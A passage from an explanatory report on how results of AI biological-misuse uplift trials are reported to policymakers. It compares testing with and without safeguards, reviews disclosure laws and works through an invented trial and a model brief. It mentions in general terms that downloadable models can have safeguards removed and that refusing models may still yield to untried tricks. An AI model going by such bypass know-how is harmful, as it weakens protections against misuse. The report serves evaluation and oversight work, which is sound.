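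| Ability without safeguards | Response with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model |
| Not dangerous | Helps | Release may be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses | The company may be able to offer the model as an online service, but should not let people download it |
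| Dangerous | Helps | The company should not release the model in any form until it has stronger safeguards |

Someone who sees only one of the two results can't tell which row applies. When Meta released Llama 3.1, it reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but Bowen and colleagues could not work out whether this referred to the model with or without safeguards. This mattered especially because anyone could download Llama and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results for both.

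Even results from tests both with and without safeguards need interpretation. An untried trick may still work on a model that refuses every request in a test, so Bowen and colleagues treat a test with safeguards as a lower limit on possible harm. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored better *with* safeguards on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. A brief can at least state which safeguards were active. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, for example, gives the dates of access (2 to 9 April 2026) and states that OpenAI's filter for biological content was off.

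### A list of metrics for beginners

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* is closer to what a busy official might read. Its author, Carter Musheno, is an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. He lists six things that an evaluation should establish:

- the harmful outcome
- the attacker, and the resources that attacker already has
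- the obstacle that the model removes
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required skill
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

These are good questions, and "the model doubles success" answers almost none of them. But the list leaves out success rates, the number of people tested and the uncertainty. Musheno himself reports that non-experts with a model had "4.7 times the odds" of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but he gives no baseline, so readers can't work out the success rate with or without the model. He does correctly call the figure odds and make clear that the study measured writing a protocol, not producing a virus.

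### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It is unclear whether a claim of "no significant uplift" would count as misleading if the trial was too small to detect uplift.

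New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by the code's safety chapter. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. Bowen and colleagues noted that a draft of the code required a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The final version kept this requirement. The public may see only a summary of the report.

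None of these three rules specifies how developers must state a change in success rates, so a developer could comply with all of them and still report only a ratio.

### Three versions of one result

Suppose the 200 people in the invented trial were science students with no laboratory experience who had eight weeks to produce a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and 100, chosen at random, could also use the model with its safeguards off.

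An alarming version might read, "Twice as many beginners produced a virus when they had the model, and the true effect could be more than sixfold. Eight people who had never worked in a laboratory succeeded while using it."

A reassuring version reads, "A randomized trial with 200 participants found no statistically significant uplift. The failure rate was 92% with the model and 96% without it, and nobody produced a dangerous virus."

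Every statement in both versions is accurate. The first leaves out that four people succeeded without the model, that 92 failed with it, and that the data are also compatible with the model making success less likely. The second leaves out that a trial of this size would probably miss a real doubling of the success rate, and its last clause is true only because nobody was asked to produce a dangerous virus.

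A sound version fits on one page. The right-hand column, which would not appear in the brief itself, gives the reason for each line.

| Line | Text of the brief | Evidence or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | In a laboratory trial, 8 in 100 beginners succeeded with the model and 4 in 100 without it. This is too few to show whether the model helped, and a large increase remains possible. | Evidence for using counts: people calculate differences more easily from them. Judgment that the uncertainty belongs in the headline. |
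| Advice | Keep the safeguards on, and do not let people download the model for now. | Judgment. |
| People and task | 200 science students with no laboratory experience had eight weeks to produce a harmless virus. Half had the model and the internet, and half had only the internet. | Evidence that this matters: trials on a computer and in a laboratory gave very different results. |
| Difference | 4 more successes per 100 people. The plausible range is from 3 fewer to 11 more. | CONSORT requires it. Evidence that printing both ends of a range costs little trust, but not for ranges that include zero. |
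| Ratio | 2 times the success rate. The plausible range is from 0.6 to 6.4 times. | CONSORT requires it. Judgment to put it after the rates, because ratios make effects seem larger even beside them. |
| Safeguards | Off. The result applies to someone who gets round them. Nobody has run the trial with safeguards on. | Judgment, based on the argument of Bowen and colleagues. |
| Date | The trial used the June 2026 version of the model. The developer released a stronger one in October. | Evidence that many findings about AI models fade within two years. |
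| Not tested | Dangerous viruses, obtaining materials, experienced biologists, and how many people would attempt an attack. | Judgment, in line with the CSIS list. |
| What would change the advice | A trial whose whole range lies below 5 extra successes per 100 would support lighter restrictions. One whose whole range lies above 5 would support stricter ones. | Judgment. STREAM asks for such a statement but does not set the number. |
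| Interests | The developer paid for the trial and supplied the model. A university ran it and wrote this brief. | CONSORT requires the sources of funding and the funder's role. |
| Withheld | The name of the virus and the laboratory methods. A government institute has read the full report and confirms these figures. | Judgment, following STREAM. |

The experiments support individual lines of the brief, but nobody has tested the whole brief on officials. It is longer than a ratio, but that may not matter much. In the pilot studies for the survey of American local officials, table length made no consistent difference.

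The threshold of 5 extra successes is the most important judgment in the brief, and a larger trial might not resolve the question it poses. To have a 90% chance of showing that the effect is below a limit d, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / [d − (p₁ − p₀)]²

If the model has no effect and the success rate is 4% in both groups, about 320 people per group are enough to rule out 5 extra successes per 100. If the model adds 4 successes per 100, ruling out 5 takes almost 12,000 people per group, because the true effect is so close to the limit. Officials therefore have to decide which policy applies while the answer is unknown. The brief recommends keeping the restrictions in the meantime, since a company can relax them later but can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Someone who gives more weight to the benefits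 of open models could reasonably choose the opposite.

### If officials read only one line

Many officials will read only the headline, and some will get it second-hand, so it has to make sense alone. That is why it includes both rates and the uncertainty. The study that reported novices as "4.16× more accurate" left both accuracy rates out of its abstract. A journalist can still turn "8 in 100 and 4 in 100" into "doubled", but anyone who looks up the source will see the baseline immediately.

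An official who gets the advice without the numbers can't tell a proven danger from a precaution, or weigh the advice against its drawbacks. Reporting only a capability level has the same weakness. Placing the advice second is a compromise. If the official has time for only one line, the adviser should pass on the headline if the decision is still open, and the advice if the decision needs only a signature.

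### Details that could help an attacker

The success rates are safe to publish, but identifying the obstacle that the model removes could show an attacker what help to ask for. The obstacle is on the CSIS list because officials need to know it to choose a safeguard. The public brief can describe it in general terms, such as "planning" or "laboratory work", and leave the specifics to a confidential annex.

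STREAM lets a developer withhold details from its published report without asking readers to rely on its word alone. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's statement about what it saw. For benchmarks, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends printing one example question with hazardous parts, such as the name of the virus, removed. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three reports they graded. OpenAI had published redacted ones in 2024, so secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

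### Who chooses the words

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from reporting "no significant difference". McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. But a safety organisation may attract more attention and funding by writing "doubled", and a company may want its model to sound powerful.

Disclosure helps readers allow for these interests. CONSORT covers funding and authors' financial and other conflicts of interest. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to the model. An evaluator can also publish separately. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

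Neither measure stops someone from choosing the most convenient true sentence after seeing the data. To guard against this, the developer can write the headline before the trial starts, with blanks for the two rates and the interval, and file it with an outside body along with the threshold that would change the advice. When the results arrive, the developer fills in the numbers. It can add its own interpretation underneath, but it can't replace "8 in 100 and 4 in 100" with "doubled" or "not significant", whichever suits it better.
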